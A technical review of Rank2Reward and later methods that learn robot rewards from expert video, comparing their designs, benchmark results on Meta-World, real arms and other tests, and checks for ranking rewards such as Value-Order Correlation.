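For the real arm, Yang and colleagues chose a method that learns more from each step, citing *A Walk in the Park* (Smith, Kostrikov and Levine, 2022). Common actor-critic methods update the critic once per step, while the newer methods make up to 20 updates. That many updates would normally make the critic overestimate values and overfit, so these methods add regularization, such as switching off random parts of the network during training. With this approach, a four-legged robot learned to walk from scratch in about 20 minutes. However, that robot relied on its own joint and motion sensors, and its reward was a fixed formula based mainly on walking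 speed. Rank2Reward faces a harder problem because it uses camera images and a reward that keeps changing as the discriminator trains.

All the Rank2Reward experiments used a frozen image encoder from *R3M* (Nair, Rajeswaran and colleagues, 2022). *R3M* trained the encoder on Ego4D, the collection of first-person videos, with two objectives that involve time. Frames close together in a clip should get similar features, and a score for how well the clip so far matches its written description should rise as the clip goes on. The features may therefore contain information about progress before the ranker's training begins. The rival methods used the same features, but a ranker may exploit this information better than a discriminator.

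### Eight tasks in simulation

Each score is a total of Meta-World's hand-written reward, averaged over three training runs with different random seeds and 10 test rollouts from each. Apart from the ranking-only agent, there were six rivals:

- GAIL rewards frames that the discriminator takes for the expert's.
- AIRL uses the same discriminator but rewards its log odds.
- VICE trains its classifier to recognize only the expert's goal states.
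- SOIL estimates the missing actions with an inverse-dynamics model and then imitates them.
- TCN learns features from the timing of frames and rewards the agent for tracking one demonstration.
- ROT matches the frames of a rollout to the frames of a demonstration.

| Task | Rank2Reward against the best rival | Rank2Reward against AIRL |
|---|---|---|
| Hammer, drawer open, button press, assembly | Clearly ahead | Clearly ahead |
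| Reach | About level | Level or slightly ahead |
| Door close | About level | At least about level |
| Push, door open | Behind ROT | Level or slightly ahead |

Four clear wins in eight tasks are unlikely to be luck, even with only three seeds. If two methods were equally good, all three runs of the first would beat all three runs of the second one time in 20, and this would happen on four or more of eight tasks less than once in a thousand. This calculation assumes that in each win, every run of the winning method beat every run of the other, which we can't confirm from the averaged curves. These results are from 2024, and Liu and colleagues have since rerun Rank2Reward as a baseline with eight seeds.

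The score is a bigger problem, because it mixes speed with reliability. Suppose a rollout lasts 250 steps and the hand-written reward is 2 per step before the drawer opens and 10 afterwards. An agent that always opens the drawer at step 200 scores 900. An agent that opens it at step 50 in 60% of rollouts, and never in the rest, averages 1,460 despite being less reliable. A clearly higher score is good evidence that a method makes more progress, but it doesn't show how often the method succeeds.

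Nair and colleagues had tested their encoder on five Meta-World tasks: pick-and-place and the four on which Rank2Reward came first. They had not trained the encoder on any of these tasks, but its features had already proved useful there. This doesn't explain why Rank2Reward beat rivals that used the same features, but it does mean that the results may be less favorable on tasks where the features miss an important detail.

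### What the ranker adds

AIRL is the most useful rival for judging the ranker. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, designed it to recover rewards that still work when the environment's dynamics change. Yang and colleagues' version keeps only its reward, the discriminator's log odds, which is Rank2Reward's reward without the ranker. Dividing the Rank2Reward formula by α, which doesn't change the best policy for a given discriminator, makes the difference plain:

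r(s)/α = (1/α) log p(s) + log D(s) − log(1 − D(s))

The reward approaches the ranking-only agent's as α shrinks toward zero, and becomes AIRL's as α grows and the first term vanishes.

By this comparison, the ranker made a large difference on four tasks and little or none on reach, push and door open. The number of stages in a task seems to explain only some of these results. One would expect the ranker to help most on tasks with several stages, where an agent can make a lot of progress before anything looks like the expert's result. This matches the large gains on hammering, opening a drawer and putting a ring onto a peg, where the robot has to get hold of something before it can move it, and the lack of a large gain on reaching, which has only one stage. But the ranker also helped a lot with pressing a button, which is nearly as simple as reaching, and it added little on opening a door,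 which takes about as many stages as opening a drawer.

### Why optimal transport won two tasks

ROT, short for regularized optimal transport, gets its reward without training a classifier. It treats each frame of a rollout as an equal share of some material and finds the cheapest way to move all of it onto the frames of a demonstration. Moving a share between two frames costs more when their features are further apart. The reward for frame t of the rollout is minus the cost of moving its share:

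r(t) = −Σ C(t, t′) μ(t, t′)

The sum runs over the demonstration's frames t′. C is the cost of matching two frames, and μ is the amount moved between them in the plan with the lowest total cost.

Suppose the features place the drawer frames A, B and C at 0, 1 and 3 on a line, and the cost is the squared distance. The demonstration shows A, B, C, while the rollout shows A, A, B because the arm reaches the handle late and never pulls. The lowest-cost plan matches A with A, A with B, and B with C, at costs of 0, 1 and 4. Each frame has a weight of one third, so the rewards are 0, −0.33 and −1.33. The frame where the arm touches the handle gets the lowest reward of the three because it is matched with the open drawer. The rollout's total reward is −1.67, which is still correctly higher than the −3.33 for a rollout that never leaves A.

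This formula ignores the order of the rollout's frames, so shuffling them would not change any of the rewards. On push and door open, then, a method that ignored frame order did noticeably better than one built on it. But on reach, the simplest task, ROT had difficulty getting a high return.

The comparison also used an incomplete version of ROT. The full method, from Haldar and colleagues, starts the policy from behavioral cloning and then penalizes it for moving away from the expert's actions, with a penalty that fades as the policy improves. Yang and colleagues removed both parts because passive video contains no actions. That was the right choice for a test of learning from video, but the result doesn't apply when the expert's actions have been recorded. On simulated Meta-World tasks, Haldar and colleagues found that the full method reached 90% of expert performance 8.9 times faster than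 the strongest earlier methods they tested.

### Six tasks on a real arm

The real robot was an xArm5, a tabletop arm with five joints. At each step, the policy received camera images and chose a small change in the gripper's position. Yang and colleagues picked two standard tasks, two in which random movement rarely succeeds (pushing past an obstacle and opening a drawer), and two in which the state of the scene is hard to measure (sweeping and drawing). Lower numbers are better throughout.

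| Task | Measure | Rank2Reward | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | Final distance from goal | 0.31 cm | 0.43 cm |
| Pushing | Final distance from goal | 0 cm | 1.26 cm |
| Pushing past an obstacle | Steps needed to learn | 4,391 | Failed |
| Drawer opening | Steps needed to learn | 6,079 | Failed |
| Sweeping | Objects left on the table | 0% | 60% |
| Drawing | Steps needed to learn | 79 | Failed |

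Even the harder tasks took less than two hours of practice, a strong result for a policy that learns from images without a hand-written reward or recorded actions. It is also the best evidence that the method works outside a simulator.

The size of the advantage is less certain. The two methods differed by only 1.2 millimeters on reaching, which is too little to matter for most purposes. GAIL did much worse or failed on the other tasks, but the table gives one figure per task, with no spread or number of attempts. "Steps needed to learn" measures how soon the robot learned a task, not how reliably it performed it afterwards. The figure of 79 steps for drawing is hard to take literally, because it would mean the robot learned to draw from images with about one seventy-seventh of the practice it needed for the drawer. The number may be in different units from the others, so it would be unwise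 to base an argument on it.

GAIL was the only method compared with Rank2Reward on the real arm. It has no ranker, and its reward comes from the discriminator's output instead of the log odds. For the easily recognized frames of an untrained arm, the output is always close to zero but the log odds still vary, so part of Rank2Reward's advantage could come from the log odds. Running AIRL on the arm would have settled whether it does.

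GAIL may also have been an easy baseline to beat, since by 2024 other methods had already far outperformed a related adversarial method on a real arm. Haldar and colleagues gave that method a single demonstration with actions, initialized it with behavioral cloning and trained it for an hour on their own arm. It succeeded on 14.6% of attempts across 14 tasks, compared with 36.1% for behavioral cloning alone and 90.1% for the full version of ROT. They attribute the adversarial method's low score to slow learning at the start. These results come from different tasks and richer demonstrations than Rank2Reward's, so they don't establish that ROT is better than Rank2Reward.

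### Ego4D: reward curves without a robot

For the Ego4D trial, Yang and colleagues used 27,000 clips of hands handling objects, each about eight seconds long. They trained on 20,000 and kept the rest for evaluation. The ranker received each clip's last frame as a goal image.

The discriminator had no agent frames to compare with the expert's, so it learned only whether a frame and a goal image came from the same clip, using frames from other clips as negative examples. As a result, it no longer penalizes a policy for drifting away from the demonstrations.

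On the four held-out clips, the reward was lower overall and rose less consistently when the goal image came from another clip. The examples on Yang and colleagues' project page include someone rearranging a plate of rice and someone unscrewing the cap of a water bottle.

The lower reward for a mismatched goal is weak evidence that the model detects progress, because a discriminator can distinguish frames and goals from different clips by differences in the background, such as a different kitchen. The rise in reward with the true goal is more informative, but the encoder was trained on Ego4D data, possibly including some of the same clips, and its training objectives already favored features that change steadily over time. The trial also didn't train a policy, so it doesn't show whether an agent could learn anything from this reward.

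### The limits that Yang and colleagues state

Yang and colleagues list the difference between human and robot bodies as another limit, besides those already mentioned (a separate model for each task, sensitivity to the background and unstable adversarial training). Most online video shows human hands, but a reward trained on it has to score a robot's gripper sensibly. They say that using such video will require features that transfer between different kinds of hands and grippers.

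Pretrained visual features, the paper's suggested remedy for the background problem, may not be enough. The experiments already used a pretrained encoder, so a robot in a busy kitchen would probably need features trained specifically to ignore irrelevant changes in the scene.

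## Alternatives to a separate discriminator

Rank2Reward freezes its ranker and trains a second network, the discriminator, to lower the reward in states that the agent visits more often than the expert did. Several later methods omit the discriminator and instead change either the progress model or the way its output becomes a reward. To judge whether these changes replace the discriminator, readers need to know whether the Rank2Reward agent in each comparison still had one, and whether the agents received a success signal that didn't come from the videos.

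### Lowering the estimate on the agent's own frames

The progress model in *PROGRESSOR* takes three images: the start of the task, the current frame and the goal. During training, all three come from one expert video, at positions i, j and g. The target is the share of the distance from start to goal that the current frame has covered:

δ = (j − i) / (g − i)

The model outputs a normal distribution over this share, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The reward is μ minus 0.4 times the distribution's entropy, a measure of its spread. For a normal distribution, the entropy is ln σ plus a constant, so a tenfold rise in σ lowers the reward by 0.92, nearly the whole range of progress from 0 to 1. The agent therefore gets less reward in frames where the model is uncertain. This is only a partial safeguard, because a model trained solely on expert frames can still give a wrong μ with a small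 σ for an unfamiliar frame.

The main safeguard, which the paper calls push-back, acts on the mean. While the agent practices, the model continues to train on expert videos with the true δ as the target. It also trains on frames from the agent's recent rollouts, with 0.9 times its own current estimate as the target. If an unfamiliar frame starts with an estimate of 0.9, its target is 0.81, and once the estimate reaches 0.81, the target drops to 0.73. Because no expert video contains the frame, nothing raises the estimate again. After seven such rounds, it is below half its original value.

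A frame that both the expert and the agent produce gets pulled two ways. If each batch holds equal numbers of expert and agent frames, the pulls balance when

d_expert(s) × (μ − δ) + d_agent(s) × (μ − 0.9μ) = 0

Solving for μ gives

μ = δ / (1 + 0.1 × d_agent(s)/d_expert(s))

The ratio in this formula is the inverse of the one that Rank2Reward's discriminator estimates. If we treat every frame separately and assume that training reaches equilibrium, push-back acts as a mild discriminator built into the progress model. A frame that the agent and the expert produce equally often keeps 91% of its progress, and a frame that the agent produces 19 times as often as the expert does keeps 34%.

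Combining the progress estimate and the penalty in one model has a drawback. In the earlier lighting example, Rank2Reward's discriminator could distinguish every agent frame by the change in the room's lighting. This subtracted the same amount from every reward, so the differences between the frozen ranker's scores remained. With push-back, the same lighting change would leave no expert data to support the estimates for agent frames, so they would all fall toward zero and the differences between them would shrink. Push-back also doesn't strengthen the entropy penalty, because its target distribution is at least as narrow as the one for expert frames and so doesn't train the model to be less certain about the agent's frames.

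### Six tasks, with and without push-back

The *PROGRESSOR* experiments used six Meta-World tasks: opening a door, opening a drawer, hammering, inserting a peg, picking and placing a puck, and reaching. Each task had 100 expert videos. The agents trained with DrQ-v2 for 1.5 million steps on the learned reward alone, with five seeds. The experiments compared PROGRESSOR with GAIL, TCN, SOIL, ROT and Rank2Reward. The Rank2Reward agent kept its discriminator and default settings, so this is one of the fairer re-runs of that method.

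*PROGRESSOR* clearly outperformed the other methods on most of the tasks. On the drawer and hammer tasks, where Rank2Reward had led in its own experiments, *PROGRESSOR* overtook all of them within a tenth of the training steps. Almost all the other methods failed completely on the door and peg tasks, whereas in Rank2Reward's original experiments every method made at least some progress on the door. The two studies may have used different demonstrations or versions of the benchmark.

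Turning push-back off lowered performance, most of all on the door and hammer tasks, which supports the view that a progress model needs some correction from the agent's own frames. But the version without push-back still beat every competing method on the drawer and reaching tasks, including Rank2Reward with its discriminator. On those two tasks, a better progress model helped more than the discriminator did, although this version still used the entropy penalty.

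According to the paper, TCN failed on all six tasks because it never trained on the agent's frames. But the model without push-back never trained on them either, and it won two tasks, so this explanation can't be complete.

On the reaching task, the return rose quickly, peaked after about a tenth of the training and then fell. It fell less without push-back. The paper's hypothesis is that push-back kept lowering the scores of an agent that already behaved much like the expert, and the balance formula gives the same result. In the earlier example, an open drawer fills 5% of the expert's frames and 80% of a successful agent's. The ratio is 16, so the estimate for the finished task settles at 1/2.6, or 0.38. The estimate for a half-open drawer settles at 0.45 if both produce it equally often, so the agent would earn more for leaving the drawer half open. Rank2Reward's discriminator has the same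 weakness, and the same remedy, repeating the last frame of each video, should help here.

Stopping push-back once the agent succeeds would also help, but someone has to know when that is. The paper proposes a factor that changes during training as future work. The evidence for 0.9 is thin. An ablation in the supplement to *PROGRESSOR* tried several factors on the hammer task with a single seed, and 0.9 gave the highest reward. (The supplement describes a factor of 0 as having no push-back. By the published formula, 0 would be the strongest push-back and 1 would leave the mean alone.)

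The real-robot experiments don't test push-back, because the robot didn't explore. A reward model trained on about 1.29 million frames of kitchen video scored recorded demonstrations, half of them failures, of four tasks. A policy then learned to copy the recorded actions, with more weight on the high-scoring parts. On average, it succeeded more often than policies trained with weights from three other visual rewards. The kitchen-video model's training data also included triplets whose middle frame came from a different video, with a target of −1. These triplets are a simple way to show a model some unfamiliar frames before practice begins, but a frame from another kitchen looks little like one of a gripper that has just missed the handle.

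### A successor that pushes toward zero

*ProgAgent* (Tan, Adineera and Kim, 2026) applies the same approach to a robot that learns several tasks in sequence and must remember the earlier ones. Its model also compares the current frame with a start and a goal. For the agent's frames, the model is trained toward a wide distribution centered on zero, whatever its current estimate is. Unlike the original push-back, this trains the model to make uncertain predictions for these frames. But the reward is the discounted change in the mean, γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), so the added uncertainty doesn't lower it directly.

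Tan and colleagues say this form guarantees that the best policy stays the same. That guarantee is empty because the shaping theorem preserves the best policy for an existing task reward, and their formulas contain no task reward.

They tested three tasks from ContinualBench, a benchmark for learning in sequence.

| Success rate | Button press | Door open | Window close |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProgAgent | 98.8% | 73.5% | 72.6% |
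| GAIL | 48.9% | 60.3% | 65.2% |
| Rank2Reward | 43.1% | 54.8% | 61.7% |

The gaps between ProgAgent and the other two are not due to the reward alone, since ProgAgent also replays experience from old tasks and protects the network weights those tasks depend on. The ablation is more informative because it keeps these parts in place. Without push-back, success on the last task fell substantially.

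Rank2Reward scored lower than GAIL on all three tasks, although it scored higher in its original experiments. The differences of 3.5 to 5.8 points are only about as large as the reported spreads, and Tan and colleagues describe the baseline as a learned ranker without mentioning a discriminator. This result is therefore weak evidence against the full method. The abstract mentions trials on a real robot, but the experiments section has no results from them.

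### Running the videos backwards

TimeRewarder never trains on the agent's frames. Its network takes two frames from positions u and v of an expert video with T frames and predicts the signed distance between them:

d = (v − u) / (T − 1)

The value of d is positive when the second frame comes later and negative when it comes earlier, so a reversed pair serves as an example of undoing the task. During practice, the network stays frozen, and the reward for each step is the predicted distance from the previous frame to the new one.

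This limits the reward an agent can get from an unfamiliar frame, but it doesn't penalize unfamiliarity. If the predictions are consistent, an agent that moves to an overrated frame gets a reward on arrival, nothing for staying, and an equal negative reward on leaving. Under Rank2Reward's level reward, the agent would get a reward at every step it stayed. But the training data enforce this consistency only between expert frames. The network could predict progress when the agent covers the camera and no loss when it uncovers it, and the agent could then accumulate reward by repeating the movement.

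The ablation without reversed pairs doesn't show whether those pairs help with unfamiliar frames. Liu and colleagues removed them by restricting the predictions to the range from 0 to 1, so the reward could no longer be negative. An agent rocking a kettle back and forth would be rewarded for each forward push without being penalized for moving it back. The sharp drops on basketball and on pushing with a stick could come from the lack of a penalty as easily as from the missing examples.

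Liu and colleagues also added reversed examples to PROGRESSOR's training. Performance improved noticeably on closing a window and opening a drawer, but stayed far behind TimeRewarder's on basketball and stick pushing. They attribute the gap to the form of PROGRESSOR's target. In a reversed example, the target is the position of an early frame relative to two later ones. With frames 10, 60 and 61, that position is (10 − 60)/(61 − 60), or −50, while ordinary targets lie between 0 and 1. A few such examples can dominate the training. TimeRewarder divides by the length of the whole video, so its targets stay between −1 and 1.

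To predict the distance more precisely, the network spreads probability over 20 bins between −1 and 1, and the program takes the average. When the network predicted the distance directly, performance dropped sharply on basketball and on lifting a nut off a peg. Liu and colleagues found that direct prediction smoothed over the short, decisive movement that follows a long preparation in both tasks.

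### The success signal behind TimeRewarder's results

Liu and colleagues tested TimeRewarder on ten Meta-World tasks with 100 videos per task, eight seeds and only 200,000 training steps, about 13% as many as the *PROGRESSOR* agents had. It learned fastest and reached the highest success rate on nine of the ten tasks, and its success on those nine was nearly perfect. On nine tasks it also beat the benchmark's hand-written shaped reward, which people often treat as an upper limit.

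All the agents in this comparison also received a binary success signal from the simulator. When Liu and colleagues removed it, no run succeeded within the 200,000 steps, although the agents had begun to complete parts of the tasks. A longer run might have succeeded, as the *PROGRESSOR* agents did after up to 1.5 million steps without such a signal. But the main result came from combining the learned reward with the success signal, so there is little reason to expect it from videos alone.

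The success signal also protects against exploitation. Liu and colleagues set its weight to ten times the largest learned reward in the first 100 rollouts. If that maximum is 0.05 per step, the signal adds 0.5 at every step where the task is complete, so finishing earns more than any exploit of the size seen early in training. The signal is zero until the first success, so it gives no protection before then, and an agent that finds a high-reward exploit early might never reach the goal.

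It's unclear whether the Rank2Reward baseline kept its discriminator. Liu and colleagues describe it only as estimating the temporal rank between frames, and they list a discriminator-based method, GAIfO, in a separate group. If they left the discriminator out, TimeRewarder beat a ranking-only agent, which was already weaker than the full method on at least four tasks in Rank2Reward's own experiments. They also don't mention push-back when describing the PROGRESSOR baseline. The comparison is good evidence that signed distances make a better reward than order labels when a success signal is present, but it provides little evidence on whether signed distances can replace a discriminator.

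Optimal transport beat Rank2Reward on two tasks in the original experiments but did badly in Liu and colleagues' experiments. They attribute this to their wider range of starting positions. The earlier wins may therefore have depended partly on a narrow range of starting positions.

In a further test on three tasks, the reward model learned from one simulated robot video and 20 videos of people doing the same task with real objects. Success was low with either source alone and much higher with both. This result is more useful for passive video than the main one, because 100 robot videos of a task are about as hard to get as a working policy. These agents also received the success signal.

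They also report good results in a second simulator, where the task was to push a cube. They describe the setup as identical to the Meta-World one but also say they trained the policies purely on the learned rewards, so it isn't clear whether the success signal was present.

### Rewarding the order of recent frames

A ranking score has no natural zero or scale, and the agent can exploit any strange frame whose score happens to be high. *Rank-Then-Act* (Maksyuta, Bredis and colleagues, 2026) bases the reward only on whether the agent's recent frames appear to be in the right order, not on the size of the score.

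They start with a vision-language model and train it on short clips of expert video. The first frame stays in place as a reference, and the program shuffles the rest. Without the shuffling, the model could number the frames in the order they arrive and always be right. The model gives each shuffled frame a rank, and its training rewards agreement between these ranks and the true order. The measure is Spearman's rank correlation:

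ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of frames and d is the difference between a frame's predicted rank and its true one. ρ is 1 for a perfect order, −1 for a reversed order, and 0 on average for a random order. If the model ranks four frames correctly but swaps the last two, Σd² is 2 and ρ is 0.8.

The model stays fixed after training. Every 15 steps, it receives the agent's last 15 frames, again with the oldest first and the rest shuffled, and predicts their order. The agent's reward is the correlation between the predicted and true orders, averaged over two different shuffles. At all other steps, the reward is zero.

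An agent that covers the camera and waits gets almost nothing under this scheme, because identical black frames have no recognizable order. A single overrated frame can't earn much either. However, an unfamiliar sequence that looks like steady progress can still earn a full reward. The model was trained only on expert clips, so its output for such a sequence is as uncertain as a ranker's output for an unfamiliar frame.

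The correlation also doesn't measure how much progress the agent makes, so the agent can exploit it in another way. Suppose a robot lifts a ball over 13 frames and drops it in the 14th, so that the last frame looks like the earliest stage. Even a perfect scorer would rank the first 13 frames in the right order and the last one below them all. Σd² is then 182, and ρ is 0.6. A robot that repeats this gets 0.6 in every window, while one that lifts the ball and holds it gets 1 once and about 0 from then on. The exploit depends on timing, since a drop halfway through the window would give about −0.5. With TimeRewarder's signed distances, a perfect model would give the drop a negative reward that cancels the reward for the lift, so the cycle would get a total of zero.

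Maksyuta and colleagues found a related problem with windows that were too short. On expert videos edited to loop forwards and backwards, the total reward rose throughout the loops with one-second windows. Windows of about three to five seconds largely avoided this.

### From a puzzle game to Meta-World

The first tests used Catrap, a Game Boy puzzle game in which the player can reach a dead end and have to backtrack. The numbers are success rates averaged over five seeds.

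| Reward | Level 2 | Level 4 | Level 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank-Then-Act | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.32 |
| Rank2Reward | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| Same scheme, scorer not trained on frame order | 0.47 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| True success signal only | 0.50 | 0.07 | 0.20 |

The lead is convincing on level 2, but on level 6 it is smaller than the spread of the results, which was 0.27 for Rank-Then-Act. Training the scorer on frame order clearly mattered, since the same scheme did much worse with an untrained scorer. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the correlation reward from that of the scorer, because Rank-Then-Act used a large pretrained vision-language model and Rank2Reward used a conventional image network. On Kirby, a longer game, agents trained with Rank-Then-Act succeeded in 7% of attempts, compared with 40% for agents trained on the true success signal. Rank2Reward wasn't part of that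 test.

When Maksyuta and colleagues trained the scorer on Meta-World videos of a robot arm, the game-playing agent succeeded in 100%, 87% and 53% of attempts on the three levels. With a scorer trained on a full playthrough of Catrap, the figures were 100%, 47% and 60%, so training on the game itself gave no clear advantage. The scorer seems to have learned something general about what purposeful change looks like. One scorer can therefore serve many tasks, whereas Rank2Reward needs a new ranker for each. However, the scorer may also reward behavior that looks purposeful but doesn't accomplish the task.

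The Meta-World results fit this interpretation. Maksyuta and colleagues trained agents on six tasks for a million steps, with four seeds, testing each method with and without a GAIL-style discriminator reward.

| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Both with ranking only | Rank-Then-Act ahead of Rank2Reward |
| Rank-Then-Act with ranking only, against methods with a discriminator | Rank-Then-Act behind |
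| Both with a discriminator | Comparable, with Rank-Then-Act ahead on opening and closing a door |

Among the later papers, the one by Maksyuta and colleagues comes closest to directly testing the discriminator, because it changes the discriminator while keeping the ranking method the same. A newer and much larger ranking model improved the ranking-only agent but didn't make up for the missing discriminator. Maksyuta and colleagues suggest two reasons: Meta-World requires a lot of exploration, and their scorer sometimes gave high rewards to plausible-looking attempts that failed, which is reward exploitation. If exploration is the problem, a discriminator would be useful even with a flawless ranker, because it pulls the agent toward the states the expert visited. The learning curves can't distinguish the two explanations.

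In a simple simulated maze, Rank-Then-Act beat Rank2Reward both with and without the discriminator, so its advantage there didn't depend on removing the discriminator. Because larger models take more computation to run, Maksyuta and colleagues compared the methods again after equal computing time. Rank-Then-Act was ahead on three of the six Meta-World tasks (opening a door, closing a door and reaching), about level on the drawer, and somewhat behind on the button and the hammer.

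Liu and colleagues tried a similar scorer for TimeRewarder, which recovers the order of 32 shuffled frames, but it did worse than signed distances. They used the differences between the scorer's successive scores as the reward, so their result isn't evidence against the correlation reward.

### Withholding reward from weak matches

*RARM* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), by a different group from the one behind Rank2Reward, uses a single video of a successful attempt as a reference. It rewards the agent only when its recent frames closely match a later part of that video than any it has matched before, so a frame that resembles nothing in the reference should earn zero.

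The network behind it compares two clips of five frames each and outputs a similarity score. It is trained on ordinary videos of people, animals and vehicles, with no robots. It is trained to give a high score to two clips from the same short stretch of a video, and a low score if one of them comes from another part of that video, comes from a different video or is played backwards. The reversed clips force the network to use the direction of motion as well as appearance.

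For a new task, the program divides the reference video into overlapping clips and gives each a progress value between 0 and 1 according to its position. During practice, it repeats four steps:

1. Compare the agent's latest clip with every clip in the reference, and find the best match.
2. Check whether the similarity passes the threshold for that reference clip.
3. Check whether the matched clip lies further along than the agent's best progress so far.
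4. Give a reward of 1 if both checks succeed, and record the new progress. Otherwise, give 0 and leave the recorded progress unchanged.

Each clip has its own threshold because some clips get higher scores than others. The program compares the reference with itself and sets each clip's threshold 0.5 below that clip's highest score. If the highest score is 3.2, the agent needs at least 2.7 to match the clip.

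The threshold is a fixed test of familiarity, much like the support estimators described earlier, so training never corrects a false match. But the second check limits the damage, because the agent can't be rewarded twice for the same progress. A false match near the end of the reference even leaves the agent worse off, because it earns a reward of 1 but raises the recorded progress, which cancels the reward for all the stages in between.

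This rule also affects robots that do the task properly. A robot that works so fast that it matches only every other clip gets half as much reward as a slow one. The reward also depends on whether an image has been visited before, which the agent can't observe. The same image gives a reward of 1 on the first visit and 0 on the second, but DrQ-v2 takes only the last three frames as input, so its critic has to learn an average of the two.

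Yang, Wang and colleagues tested nine simulated tasks, four from Meta-World and five longer ones from the LIBERO benchmark. With five seeds and a million steps, their method had the best overall success rates among the rewards they compared, including three based on vision-language models. Using the similarity score itself as the reward did worse, which supports rewarding only new progress. In an ablation on one task from each benchmark, removing the threshold lowered performance, as did making it so strict that it rejected nearly everything and left the agent with an almost sparse reward.

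Rank2Reward wasn't among the baselines, so these results don't show which method is better. The agents also had more help than video alone provides. They received a reward of 5 for success and a penalty of 0.5 per step, and on the LIBERO tasks the simulator started many rollouts partway through a demonstration. Restoring an intermediate state requires simulator access, which a video can't provide.

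Matching against any point in the reference should let a robot recover from a disturbance. To test this, Yang, Wang and colleagues pushed the arm away in the middle of LIBERO attempts. Success fell from 95.6% without a push to 78.9% after a 10-centimeter displacement and 48.2% after a 20-centimeter one. With Robometer, the best competing method, it fell from 48.8% to 34.7% and 23.7% under the same conditions. Both methods lost about half their success at the larger displacement, so the absolute difference between them after a push comes mostly from how well the agents had already learned the tasks.

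The real-robot tests started from π0, a general-purpose robot policy that already succeeded occasionally. Each method adjusted π0 over 90 practice rollouts and was then tested on 30 attempts.

| Task | Before practice | Success signal only | Robometer | RARM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening a drawer | 10 | 23 | 20 | 29 |
| Picking up an eraser | 5 | 20 | 20 | 25 |
| Handing over an object | 2 | 14 | 5 | 23 |
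| Folding clothes | 2 | 7 | 9 | 25 |

Folding clothes is the most impressive result, since complete folds were too rare at first for a success signal to help much. The handover shows that a bad progress reward can be worse than none, since Robometer's agent succeeded 5 times and the agent with only the success signal succeeded 14 times. The table gives one count per case, so it doesn't show how much the results would vary if the training were repeated.

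An operator still labeled every practice rollout as a success or a failure, and the reference video came from one of π0's own successes, so the method suits a robot that can already do the task sometimes. One small experiment suggests that a generated video could replace the recorded one. On a Meta-World pulling task, a video generator produced the reference from an image of the scene and a written instruction, and the agents learned about as well as with a real recording.

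Even a good reference has limits. Yang, Wang and colleagues note that repeated motions can match several points in the video, and that a camera may not show whether a grasp is firm. They also leave open what happens when the robot finds a solution quite different from the reference. A single reference may give no credit for a valid alternative that a discriminator trained on several demonstrations could accept.

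### Penalties and outside signals

The last column concerns only policy learning. "Not stated" means that the paper's description of its Rank2Reward baseline doesn't mention a discriminator.

| Method | What limits reward in unfamiliar states | What it used besides expert videos | Result against Rank2Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank2Reward | A discriminator trained on the agent's frames | Nothing | – |
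| PROGRESSOR | Push-back on the agent's frames, and a penalty for uncertainty | A goal image, which an expert video can supply | Ahead on most of six tasks; discriminator kept |
| ProgAgent | Push-back toward zero | A goal image | Ahead on three tasks; discriminator not stated |
| TimeRewarder | No direct penalty; apparent backward movement costs reward | A success signal | Highest success on nine of ten tasks; discriminator not stated |
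| Rank-Then-Act | Reward only for the order of frames within a window | Nothing, though adding a discriminator helped on Meta-World | Ahead when neither has a discriminator, comparable when both do |
| RARM | No reward for weak matches or for repeating progress | A success signal, and simulator resets on LIBERO | No comparison |

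## Checking a ranking reward before and during training

A designer can run the first three checks below before the robot starts practicing, since they need only a trained ranker and some video. They test only the ranking score, because the discriminator can't be trained until the robot has produced frames. The fourth check runs during training and covers both parts of the reward.

### Order on unseen expert videos

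The easiest check is to hold out some expert videos when training the ranker, then see whether its scores rise as each video progresses. The usual measure is Value-Order Correlation (VOC), the Spearman correlation between a model's scores for the frames of an expert video and the frames' true order. *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners* (Ma, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) introduced it. Rank-Then-Act uses the same statistic as a reward.

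Suppose a video has five frames, and the ranker's scores give them the ranks 1, 2, 4, 3 and 5. The third and fourth frames are each one place off, so the squared errors add up to 2:

VOC = 1 − (6 × 2) / (5 × 24) = 0.9

Ma and colleagues wanted a test they could run on dozens of robot datasets without training a policy for each. They chose expert videos because progress in them should rise with time. Even a perfect model should get a lower VOC on a video full of failed grasps and retries, so such videos don't belong in the average. *Beyond Monotonic Progress* (2026) computes VOC only on clean successes and tests retries and failures separately.

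A low VOC on clean videos is a good reason to stop, because it means either that the ranker has memorized its training videos or that single frames don't show how far along the task is. A high VOC is much less informative.

VOC depends only on the order of the scores, so u(s), p(s) and log p(s) all get the same value. A ranker can get a perfect 1 even if its scores have spread so far that log p is flat for half the task. Plotting log p over a few of the videos shows whether the reward still rises near the end.

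VOC also barely drops when a ranker misorders neighboring frames. If a ranker swaps frames 1 and 2, 3 and 4, and so on through a 100-frame video, its VOC is still 0.9994, but its score falls on 50 of the 99 steps. An agent rewarded for changes in the score would get a reward with the wrong sign about half the time. These errors are easy to see in the share of neighboring pairs ranked in the right order, which here is only 49 out of 99.

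The main limitation of VOC is that it doesn't test the reward on states the expert never visited. In the earlier floor plan, the ranker that sent the robot into the pit would get a VOC of 1 on any video of the expert's route. *ViVa* (2026) also cautions that even among models that do well on this kind of measure, a higher correlation with time doesn't necessarily mean better estimates.

Liu and colleagues computed VOC for TimeRewarder on 100 unseen expert videos but left out Rank2Reward because, they said, it expresses progress as a reward and not as a value. Rank2Reward's ranker still scores every frame, so anyone who trains one can compute its VOC.

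A ranker that relies on a wall clock also passes this check, but scoring a video of the idle scene that lasts as long as a demonstration should reveal the problem. Nothing relevant to the task changes in that video, so if the score rises, the ranker is probably responding to the clock, the daylight or a slowly shifting camera.

### Failed attempts

The next check is whether failures score below successes. The basketball and window examples mentioned earlier come from a test in which Liu and colleagues compared one successful and one failed attempt at each task. On basketball, both Rank2Reward and TimeRewarder distinguished a grasp without a lift from a completed attempt. PROGRESSOR's estimate leveled off after the grasp, and VIP, a model that measures progress toward a goal image, did not detect the partial progress at all.

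When the robot mimed opening a window in the air, the estimates from both VIP and Rank2Reward wrongly rose, while TimeRewarder's rose only when the robot made real contact. Four clips can show that this error is possible, but not how common it is, and the Rank2Reward curves may not include a discriminator's penalty.

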